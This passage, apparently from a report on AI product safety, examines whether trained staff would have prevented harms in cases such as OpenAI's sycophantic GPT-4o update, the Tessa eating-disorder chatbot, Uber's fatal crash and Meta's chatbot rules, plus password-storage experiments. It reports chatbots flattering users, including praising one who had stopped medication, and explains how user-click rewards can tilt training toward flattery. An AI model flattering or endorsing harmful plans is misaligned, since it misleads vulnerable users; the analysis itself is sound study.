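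These are counts of people who brought a point up, so the other 26 did not necessarily have good guidance. All 35 came from one company, which had an AI ethics board and AI governance tools, and all had already worked on reducing risk. Developers at a start-up probably have less help. But most of the IBM agents handled tasks such as customer support, IT and internal company services, so their developers had less reason than a team building a consumer chatbot to think about teenagers or people in crisis.

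### Building on a model from elsewhere

Developers who build on someone else's model have less information for judging its risks. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 16 such developers, surveyed another 86, and sorted 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm.

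At least 78% of the developers surveyed rated each type of failure very or extremely important to address. But most of the work that the 16 interviewees described came late in development. Fourteen talked about testing their system for failures, while only five talked about studying what was known about the model beforehand. Only three mentioned working out who the users would be and what might be sensitive for them, which is the first step in the ISO/IEC procedure. Testing cannot fully make up for skipping that step, because a team that never considered whether children would use its product is unlikely to test it with the questions children ask.

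Half of the interviewees relied on their suppliers to prevent failures. One said of models from Meta that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Relying on a supplier is not unreasonable for a small team, since a large lab can do far more testing, but the lab may not know who will use the finished product.

Gao and colleagues also compared the developers' concerns with the incidents. Developers rated irresponsible or unintended use the least important concern, but it played a part in 30.9% of the reported incidents, for example when an employer let software dismiss staff without a person checking. The researchers take this as a sign that developers pay too little attention to how people will use their products. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Scores ranged only from 4.21 to 4.56 out of five, so even the lowest-rated concern was considered important. The incident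 database also includes self-driving cars and other systems that few of these developers work on, and it depends heavily on what journalists report.

The survey is weak evidence that a lack of knowledge is the main problem. Although 86% of respondents agreed that they lacked technical knowledge, at least 64% agreed with each challenge on the list, including 85% for missing benchmarks, 83% for too few staff, 79% for policies that were hard to interpret, and 74% for a shortage of money and time. In the interviews, where people had to name the challenges themselves, only three of 16 mentioned a knowledge gap, while six mentioned missing benchmarks and six mentioned a lack of money or time.

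Some practices clearly varied with company size. Two developers both knew that data could leak. Company policy required one of them to encrypt datasets before transferring them. The other, who worked in a small team, had only a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would not leave the office.

### Assuming that someone else has checked

The term "diffused responsibility" comes from psychology, where it describes how each bystander in an emergency is less likely to help when others are present. In product development, the other bystanders are usually other teams, and nobody can see whether those teams have acted.

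Peter, one of the product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed, said that so many teams had to approve a product before release that he trusted his colleagues to have dealt with responsibility already. He admitted that this might be "a cop-out". Developers at IBM limited their responsibility to their own component. One said, "I'm the tech guy", and left regulatory concerns to the organisation. Developers who rely on a well-known supplier also leave responsibility to another team, but that team works for a different company and they may never speak to it.

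Adding reviewers may not help if each relies on the others. Suppose three teams could each catch a risk, but each looks for it only 30% of the time because it counts on the other two. If they act independently, the chance that nobody looks is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. With one team that knows the job is its own and looks 90% of the time, that chance is only 10%.

Passing a decision to another team is often right. A developer in the study by Gao and colleagues knew little about data privacy law, so he took such questions to the legal or compliance team and stopped if they said no. That counts as escalation because someone received the question and answered it, whereas Peter had asked nobody. Meta's automated reviews could have the same weakness if product staff assume that the system will find whatever they leave out.

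Some cases that look like diffused responsibility are caused by competing priorities. One IBM developer's agent depended on a tool from another team, and that team's code contained a vulnerability. Everyone knew whose code it was, so clearer job descriptions would not have sped up the fix. The other team had more urgent work, and the developer's team had to look for a workaround.

When the problem is an unexamined assumption, a question may be enough to expose it. Several product managers told Smith and colleagues that the interview made them notice things they had been missing, and Peter started reading up when he received the questions in advance. Nobody checked whether this changed their later decisions. People may also hesitate to ask questions when they don't know what their employer expects. Respondents who were unsure of those expectations reported slightly more discomfort about raising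 concerns, at 3.2 on a five-point scale against 2.9 for the rest.

### Which gaps are which

The table sorts the main findings by what is missing. The columns report different people's answers to different questions, so the numbers within a row can't be compared.

| What is missing | People in product-related jobs (303) | IBM agent developers (35) | Developers using others' models (86 surveyed, 16 interviewed) |
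|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training: 39% | Guidance on identifying risks: 9 | Technical knowledge: 86% of survey |
| Method | A clear idea of what responsibility looks like: 77% | Ways to assess risk: 10; mature controls: 13 | Benchmarks: 85% of survey |
| Incentive | Incentives for responsible use: 37% | Engineering cost as an obstacle: 22 | Money and time: 74% of survey |
| A clear owner | Clarity about their own role: 17% | Risks seen as another team's: 15 | Reliance on suppliers: 8 interviewees |

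The developers knew that models invent facts and leak data, so general awareness is no longer the main knowledge gap. They said less about harms that depend on who the user is, such as misplaced trust. A specialist could explain many of these harms in an afternoon.

Some methods for judging AI risk exist but have not reached the product managers and engineers who need them. Examples include starting from the likely users and drawing a bow-tie diagram, which maps a hazard's causes and consequences. A course can teach these methods, but others don't exist yet. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. A course cannot supply a threshold that experts have not agreed on.

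Teaching staff more about risk seems least likely to fix the problem of incentives. The IBM developers had all worked on risk before, and cost still came up more often than anything else. A training course would not change the rewards for shipping that Jae described. Complaints about cost and deadlines are too common, and too consistent with what ethics staff say, to dismiss, though product staff may sometimes make them when they don't know how to do the work.

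All these studies probably underestimate the knowledge gap, because people can report a missing budget but not a danger they have never heard of. If the manager of the chatbot memory feature does not know that an agreeable chatbot can reinforce a delusion, she won't list that risk as a difficulty and might well be among the 27% who ticked "none".

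## When AI products did harm, was missing expertise the cause?

Many of the people who decide what AI products do have no safety training, and some of those products have hurt people. One way to test whether missing expertise contributed to a harmful decision is to ask what a well-trained person would have done in the same job, with the same deadline, pay and power to delay a release. If that person would probably have chosen differently, missing expertise was part of the cause. Training would not have helped if they would have made the same choice, or argued for a better one and been overruled.

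The imagined training can include only what was known at the time. A course in early 2025 could have covered flattery by chatbots, which researchers had written about for years, but not the lessons OpenAI drew in May from its own mistake. Nobody can rerun a launch, so each answer below is a judgment about what a trained person would have done.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI updated it every few months by combining many small changes that its staff had tested separately. The April update combined new work on user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI now thinks that together they made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty.

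Adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, a user writes that he has stopped taking his medication and feels wonderful, and training compares a candid reply with a flattering one. The main signal gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.4 and 0.9. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. If they count for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68. An engineer can make that change by editing one number, and the edit doesn't look like a decision about how the model responds to people who are ill.

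OpenAI's engineers produced many versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

HH then went through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced model designers talk to a new model at length and judge whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and extravagant in its praise of users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

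OpenAI's own account is milder. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but says that some of them worried more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, people with relevant experience had doubts before the launch, but the accounts differ on how clearly anyone named the danger. This difference matters because "too gushing" sounds like a complaint about taste and doesn't identify the hazard of a model agreeing with people who are losing touch with reality.

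Nobody could back up the doubts with a number. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process, which included no test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technologists at US government agencies, lists public datasets for testing sycophancy. Whoever made the decision therefore had to weigh good test scores and positive user feedback against these doubts. OpenAI launched because of the user feedback, and has since called this the wrong decision.

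OpenAI began rolling out HH, an update to ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea had potential. In one of the more serious reports, described by Georgetown Law, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated them for speaking the truth "so clearly and powerfully". By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. HH had been live for roughly four days in a product with some 500 million weekly users.

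OpenAI promised to make behaviour problems a reason to block a launch, add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. Three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

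The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG stayed the default until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They do not attribute all of these cases to one version, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it.

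### Would a trained product lead have stopped it?

A product lead who had taken a good course would have known why flattery can be dangerous and how to turn the testers' unease into evidence. She could have asked for 200 test conversations in which a user gives up medication, describes a conspiracy or announces a divine mission, and run them on both HH and GG. If HH had endorsed the user's plan in 60 of them and GG in 20, the gap would have been about five times what chance typically produces. An A/B test can't do this because only about 0.07% of the people in it are at risk, whereas every conversation in the test set is relevant.

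A psychiatrist could have helped write those conversations. The people who raised concerns were model designers, who remarked that the model felt off. A psychiatrist might have explained why warm agreement is the wrong response to someone in a manic episode, and that explanation would have been harder to dismiss.

She would probably have held HH back for a week or two. OpenAI released updates so often that a short delay would have mattered little, and she would have had a figure to show her superiors. But the return rate would still have counted in HH's favour, and the people who ran the vibe check could advise against a release but apparently couldn't stop it.

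Training looks much less likely to have changed the decision about GG. By the end of April the whole company knew about sycophancy. OpenAI was aware of the danger but still accepted a flattering model for three more months because the alternative was worse at mathematics and coding. That may even have been a defensible trade, since most users were not at risk and many benefited from the better model.

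Commercial pressure also continued after the chatbot was made safer. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition had never been stronger. A product lead with a psychiatrist's knowledge would have received the same message.

### What the lawsuits have revealed

OpenAI faces many lawsuits, which often bring internal documents to light, but so far they have shown little about who approved the April update (HH) or why. Turley was overseeing the update, but neither OpenAI nor the New York Times reporters name the person who made the final decision. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who was accountable for authorising the release, and the question still seems to have no public answer.

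The main private cases are at an early stage. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that California's Judicial Council combined suits over GPT-4o from several counties into one proceeding in San Francisco. The judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

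Eight American states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They cite sycophancy and the models' imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). If the states are right, OpenAI wanted the behaviour, and training its staff to recognise it would not have prevented it. The claim seems doubtful for HH, which the company withdrew within days, but it fits better with the decision to keep GG. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the model (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

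*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that before GPT-4o first came out in 2024, Altman personally overruled the safety team and squeezed months of safety testing into a single week. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports sworn testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's suit against Altman. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She left OpenAI in 2024, so the model can't have been the April 2025 update. If both accounts are right, OpenAI had specialists and a review board at the time, and its chief executive bypassed them.

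Much of the litigation also concerns versions other than HH. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. HH was released two weeks later, so the decision made on 25 April could not have contributed to his death. OpenAI told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot had also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended.

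Before that spring, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A person with safety training might have made more difference here than in any single launch decision, because she could have asked months earlier why the company wasn't looking for those signs.

### Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot

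Tessa is the case where missing expertise explains the most. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered this chatbot on its website to help prevent eating disorders. Psychologists had designed its content, and a company called Cass ran the software. Tessa was originally rule-based, meaning it could only choose among replies that people had written in advance, though it could still choose an unhelpful one.

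This version had good evidence behind it. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa or join a waiting list (*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*). At three and six months, the women who had used Tessa were somewhat less preoccupied with their weight and shape than those on the waiting list.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published its advice that she cut calories and weigh herself every week. Slimming clubs ordinarily give such advice, but it is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, pending an investigation, just as it was closing its human-staffed helpline. The public reports describe bad advice but no known injury, so this may have been a near miss.

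Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, told NPR, the American public radio network, that a 2022 upgrade had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told the charity about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. Who is right depends on the contract, which neither side has published. Either way, the trial had tested the prewritten replies, so its results no longer showed that the software was safe once it could compose its own.

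An engineer at Cass who knew a little about eating disorders would have realised, when preparing that upgrade, that a feature suitable for most of the company's customers might give weight-loss tips to the people most likely to be harmed by them. She could have left it off for this customer or asked the psychologists to test it for an afternoon. Neither step would have taken much time or money, and there is no sign that Cass stood to gain from having the feature on Tessa in particular. So a trained person with the same incentives would very likely have chosen differently.

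However, the psychologists and NEDA did have the expertise. A rule requiring Cass to get the charity's approval before changing how Tessa produced its answers would have worked about as well as a course, without depending on one engineer remembering what she had learned. NEDA also had some reason to look more closely, because the head of another eating disorder charity had complained in October 2022 about Tessa's advice on "healthy" snacks, according to NPR.

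### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary but had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

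The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles an hour, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.

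With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected an imminent collision. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. Braking at once could not have prevented the collision, but by a rough calculation it would have cut the speed at impact from 39 miles an hour to between 15 and 25. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, since the two systems could interfere with each other. Each choice had a sensible engineering reason, but together they left the operator as the only protection. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

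The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures and poor supervision of operators, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no safety manager and no formal safety plan. Managers could watch video of the operators at work but rarely did.

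A safety engineer would have seen the problem with relying on the operator. Aviation researchers have known for decades that people supervising a machine that nearly always works stop paying attention to it, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. An engineer who drew the bow-tie diagram from the last section would have found that a bored operator was the only control between a software error and a death. Checking the video would have cost little, so a trained manager would probably have started doing it. She might well have failed to get a second operator put back in every car, because that would have roughly doubled the wage bill for testing.

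The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, an operations manager at Uber, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash. Miller warned that the test cars were routinely having accidents, often because of operators' poor conduct, and recommended putting two people in each car. Five days is very little time for a large company to act on an email, so this doesn't show that Uber would have ignored the advice. But a safety manager with the power to ground the cars could have done so the same day.

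Uber stopped its tests after the crash. When it resumed them in December 2018, it used two operators per car, monitored them in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also began setting up the kind of safety management system the NTSB recommended. Uber could technically have done all of this before the crash, but the death changed its incentives as well as its knowledge. In 2020 Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

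### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Meta had the specialists that Uber lacked. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's lawyers, policy staff, engineers and chief ethicist had approved rules allowing its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children (reprinted by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). The rules were in *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should accept from the chatbots when building and training them.

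The rules distinguished between ways of describing a child's appearance and prohibited some for children under 13, so somebody had considered the subject closely and still drawn the line in the wrong place. Other parts of the document were strict. For example, they prohibited chatbots from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages about children were mistakes, contradicted the company's policies and should never have been there. Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone also admitted enforcement had been inconsistent, and that Meta had not revised some other passages Reuters had flagged.

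The passages may have been a mistake, as Stone says. A chief ethicist who approves 200 pages may not read every example, and each department may have assumed that another had checked the parts about children. Lawyers and engineers are not specialists in child protection. If so, Meta either had the wrong experts or used the right ones badly, and a better review might have caught the passages.

Internal Meta messages that became public in January 2026 make this explanation harder to accept for the product as a whole. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters reprint, describes the messages, which New Mexico's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to let adults create romantic chatbots that posed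 as minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, thought the approach to sexualised companions was unwise and predicted a backlash.

Leadership accepted some of the advice and rejected the rest. A colleague relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romantic conversations with chatbots that posed as minors. But according to a meeting summary from February 2024, Zuckerberg also wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". The next month an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn off the chatbots, and that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

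Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking, and Stone argues that even these documents show Zuckerberg ordering restrictions. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages, so they show what employees understood the decision to be. Even so, the safety staff recognised the danger and proposed a specific control, which people with more power rejected.

Outsiders had raised the subject too. Senator Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* refers to a September 2023 letter to Zuckerberg on the same topic, sent before Meta released the companions. After the Reuters story, Meta blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*. In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version.

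New Mexico later won its case. A jury awarded $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health, and a judge later added $567 million, as Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports. The second sum is for treatment and prevention programmes, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Both decisions concern the general effects of Meta's apps on young people's mental health, so they do not settle the dispute over who decided what about the chatbots.

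If a product manager with Sinha's training and only the usual authority had been in charge of the companions, she would probably have asked for parental controls and received the same refusal. Training might have removed the worst passages from the written standards, but it would not have given anyone the power to overrule the chief executive.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Knowledge | Method | Authority | Incentive | Would training have changed the decision? |
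|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, launch of HH | In the company, but vague by the time of the decision | No test for sycophancy | Testers could advise but apparently not block | Ratings and return rates favoured launch | Probably |
| GPT-4o, return to GG | Widespread by then | Tests in preparation | Leaders could have gone back further | Better mathematics and coding | Probably not |
| Tessa | At NEDA and among the psychologists, apparently not at Cass | No expert review of the upgrade | NEDA says nobody asked it | Little to gain from the feature | Very likely |
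| Uber | Some staff saw the danger | No safety plan | No safety manager | Cheaper testing with one operator | Some of the choices |
| Meta's companions | Safety staff put it in writing | Specific controls proposed | Leaders overruled the specialists | Leaders wanted fewer restrictions | Probably not |

In all of these cases somebody knew about the danger, or would have recognised it at once if asked. The cases differed in how far that person was from the decision. At Cass the psychologists were outside the company, and at OpenAI the designers raised doubts but had no numbers to support them. Training product staff helps most in situations like these two, where a decision-maker who knows what to ask can get the knowledge with little effort. It helps less in a case like Meta's, where the people at the top already had the knowledge.

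An earlier episode at OpenAI suggests that incentives matter. In 2020 the company supplied the model behind Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and some users became dependent on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI and Replika stopped working together after an internal debate, and that in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. OpenAI's staff knew less about chatbots and mental health then than in 2025. But the company had no mass-market chatbot, and losing one customer was presumably much easier than holding back an update for hundreds of millions of people. The reporters do not say exactly why the two companies separated, so this is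 only suggestive.

These cases are included because something went wrong, so they can't show how often missing expertise leads to harm. When a product manager recognises a hazard and changes a default, no reporter writes about it and no agency investigates. Launches that untrained staff got right, through luck or good sense, also go unreported.

Suppose that companies launch 1,000 AI features, that ten of them do serious harm, and that no trained person took part in eight of those ten. Whether this is evidence for training depends on how many of the 1,000 launches lacked a trained person. If 800 did, the rate of harm is 1% with or without one, and training made no difference. If 500 did, the rate is 1.6% without a trained person and 0.4% with one, so harm was four times as common without training. If 950 did, harm was almost five times as common where a trained person was present, perhaps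 because companies send their experts to the most dangerous products. Nobody has counted how many real launches that did no serious harm lacked a trained person, so we can't tell which of these cases is closest to the truth.

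## Does staff training help developers who are not security specialists?

Software security researchers can give many developers the same task, change one condition and score the code, which isn't possible in a real launch. Several of these experiments have used password storage, which has an agreed right answer. As with many safety-critical product decisions, mistakes in password storage don't show up in a demonstration, because the website still works.

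### What secure storage requires

A website can check passwords without storing them. It stores a hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the database gets only the hashes.

The thief can still guess passwords. If he has a list of ten million common passwords and a computer that calculates a billion simple hashes a second, he can hash the whole list in a hundredth of a second and look for matches among all the site's users at once. If the site creates a random string, called a salt, for each user and hashes it together with the password, he has to hash the list again for every user. Functions such as bcrypt and PBKDF2 also repeat the hashing many times. With 10,000 repetitions, the list takes him 100 seconds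 per user, or about three years for a million users.

Developers often confuse hashing with encryption, which anyone with the key can undo. Some use Base64, which only writes the same text in a different alphabet and needs no key to undo.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) scored the security of password storage from 0 to 7. They gave one point each for hashing and salting, and the rest for details such as a random salt and enough repetitions of the hash. Six points correspond to good industry practice. The seventh requires a hash function that uses a lot of memory, so that guessing passwords takes more computing resources.

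### Students, freelancers and company developers

Researchers gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to build user registration for a social network. They told half to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use, and did not mention security in their task description. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students. Of the 20 students not told to store the passwords securely, two tried to and neither succeeded. Of the 20 who were told to, 14 tried and 12 succeeded to some degree, meaning they at least hashed the passwords.

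Some students said they would have taken more care at a real company. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to finish its website (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). The statistics exclude one freelancer who had suspected a study. Of the 21 freelancers given the security instruction, 13 hashed the passwords in their first submissions, compared with 4 of the 21 without it.

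The pretence seems to have made little difference. In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) told freelancers that a similar task was research, and 15 of 22 instructed freelancers wrote secure code, compared with 5 of 21 uninstructed ones. In *Don't Blame Developers!*, Naiakshina (2020) also studied 36 developers employed by companies, who knew they were in a study. They wrote significantly more secure code than the students, but the instruction had a significant effect on them too. In *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) report that the instruction also mattered when freelancers reviewed code instead of writing it.

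### Attention and knowledge

The uninstructed students gave different reasons for storing passwords in plain text. Eight said they hadn't known that hashing and salting were important, and two wrongly believed their code was secure. Another eight apparently knew they should protect the passwords. Two of them said security wasn't part of the task, three cared more about making the feature work, and three gave no reason. The remaining two tried to store the passwords securely but failed. So about half lacked knowledge, and most of the others had some but didn't use it. The students gave these explanations afterwards, though, and a student might claim to have forgotten something she never knew.

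An unintended effect in a pilot study suggests that at least some students knew about secure password storage. After finishing the task, they filled in a questionnaire, and its questions about password storage led some of them to go back and secure their code. Developers also don't need to memorize the details. All 12 students who succeeded copied their security code from websites, so they mainly needed a reason to search for it.

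A reminder about security helped the freelancers, but many still lacked the knowledge to store passwords well. When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the supposed start-up replied, "Could you also store it securely?" Of the 18 freelancers who received this request, 12 then hashed the passwords, but only four reached six points. Three of the others used encryption and three used Base64. One freelancer called the job "a piece of cake" and ten minutes later sent code that used MD5 without a salt. MD5 is an outdated function that is much too fast to protect passwords.

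Some freelancers also seem to have regarded security as extra work. At a fee of €100, 11 of 31 accepted the job when the description asked for secure storage, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't. One asked for another €20 to add it later. The difference in acceptance rates slightly complicates the main result, because freelancers who accepted a job that mentioned security may have been more confident about it than those who declined. But the students had no such choice, and the instruction affected them at least as much.

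One drawback of explicit instructions is that somebody has to think of each one. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) tested a more general remedy. They recruited 138 developers online to write code for storing a password, and asked 61 of them to first write a specification describing how the code should behave. They hoped that planning would bring security to mind. Those 61 averaged 1.03 points out of 7, and the other 77 averaged 0.47. The difference was statistically significant, but both averages are very low. The exercise was short and allowed rough code, so developers probably lost some points for details they would have filled in at work. Even so, only two of the 138 reached six points.

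Many of these developers were confident. One had eight years of experience, claimed to have built login systems hundreds of times, and scored 3. Another stored the password without hashing or salting it, called this the best way, and scored 0. On average, developers who seemed sure of their method scored 0.79 and those who admitted its limits scored 0.63, so confidence was almost useless as a guide to quality. This is a problem for any system that relies on developers to escalate, because those who are sure they are right have no reason to ask anyone.

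But Hallett and colleagues also found that developers had not always used what they knew. One developer stored the password directly and scored 0. When the researchers then asked about threats, that developer described a salted hash that would have earned at least three points.

### Would a course have helped?

These experiments test training only indirectly, because the researchers recorded what developers had already studied and did not randomly assign anyone to a security course.

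Two of the first 20 students tied for the highest self-rated security expertise, with 23 on a scale from 4 to 28. The one whose task included the security instruction scored 5.5 for password storage, and the other stored the passwords in plain text. The student with the lowest rating, 8, also had the instruction and scored 6 by using a ready-made function, although the rest of that student's feature didn't work. Three students are too few to prove much, but a course that raised a student's self-rating from 8 to 23 might not have changed much in a task that never mentioned security.

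Across all 40 students, security classes had no significant effect (odds ratio 1.39, confidence interval 0.29 to 7.02), so the classes could have been useless or very useful. The result for the 20 uninstructed students is more informative. None of them stored the passwords securely, although some had almost certainly taken a security class, since the median student had taken one.

Other data on developers' backgrounds are mixed. In the study by Hallett and colleagues, the 59 developers with a formal qualification in computing averaged 0.81 points and the 79 without one averaged 0.65, but the difference was not significant. Those who reported more experience with cryptography scored somewhat higher, but people who choose to study cryptography may differ in other ways. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an earlier study of 307 GitHub users in which security courses had a significant effect, but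 elsewhere in the paper they write that those users' security background made no difference.

All of these studies scored written code, and none counted vulnerabilities in that code once it was in production. Whether a course looks effective can depend on how it is measured. A quiz at the end of a secure-coding course tests people who are already thinking about security, and so does a coding exercise set by the teacher, because it amounts to an explicit instruction to consider security. A harder test would be an ordinary task some weeks later that does not mention security.

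Suppose that 20% of developers think about password security without being asked, and 25% know how to store passwords securely. If the two are independent, 5% will store them securely. A course that raises knowledge to 75% without changing attention would increase that figure to 15%. An explicit instruction that everyone follows would increase it to 25% without the course and 75% with it. The course therefore adds 10 percentage points without the instruction and 50 with it. The real figures will differ, and a good course should also increase attention. But a quiz tests knowledge, so it would show a 50-point gain even if no one at work ever gives the instruction.

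Research on general security awareness training also gives reason to doubt that a course is enough by itself. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent simulated phishing emails to employees of a large American healthcare organisation and randomly varied the training people received after falling for one. Trained employees did barely better than untrained ones. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before, and most people spent very little time on the training material.

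McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave students and professional developers short scenarios that each required an ethical choice. Telling some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had no observable effect on their choices.

The two failures probably have different causes. Hospital employees know about phishing, but they open emails while thinking about something else, and training from months earlier doesn't come to mind. People reading a written scenario are already paying attention, so the code of ethics would have had to add knowledge or motivation to help them. A principle such as avoiding harm adds little if readers already agree with it and are unsure which option is harmful. The instruction "Store the password securely"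 is much more specific, because it names both the thing to protect and the action to take.

Neither result applies directly to product staff. An employee decides in seconds whether to click a link, whereas a product manager may spend weeks planning a feature and has time to remember what she learned. The phishing trial may therefore underestimate how much training could help her. It is better evidence against the short annual course that employees rush through, which is also the cheapest kind for a company to buy.

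### When an AI tool writes the code

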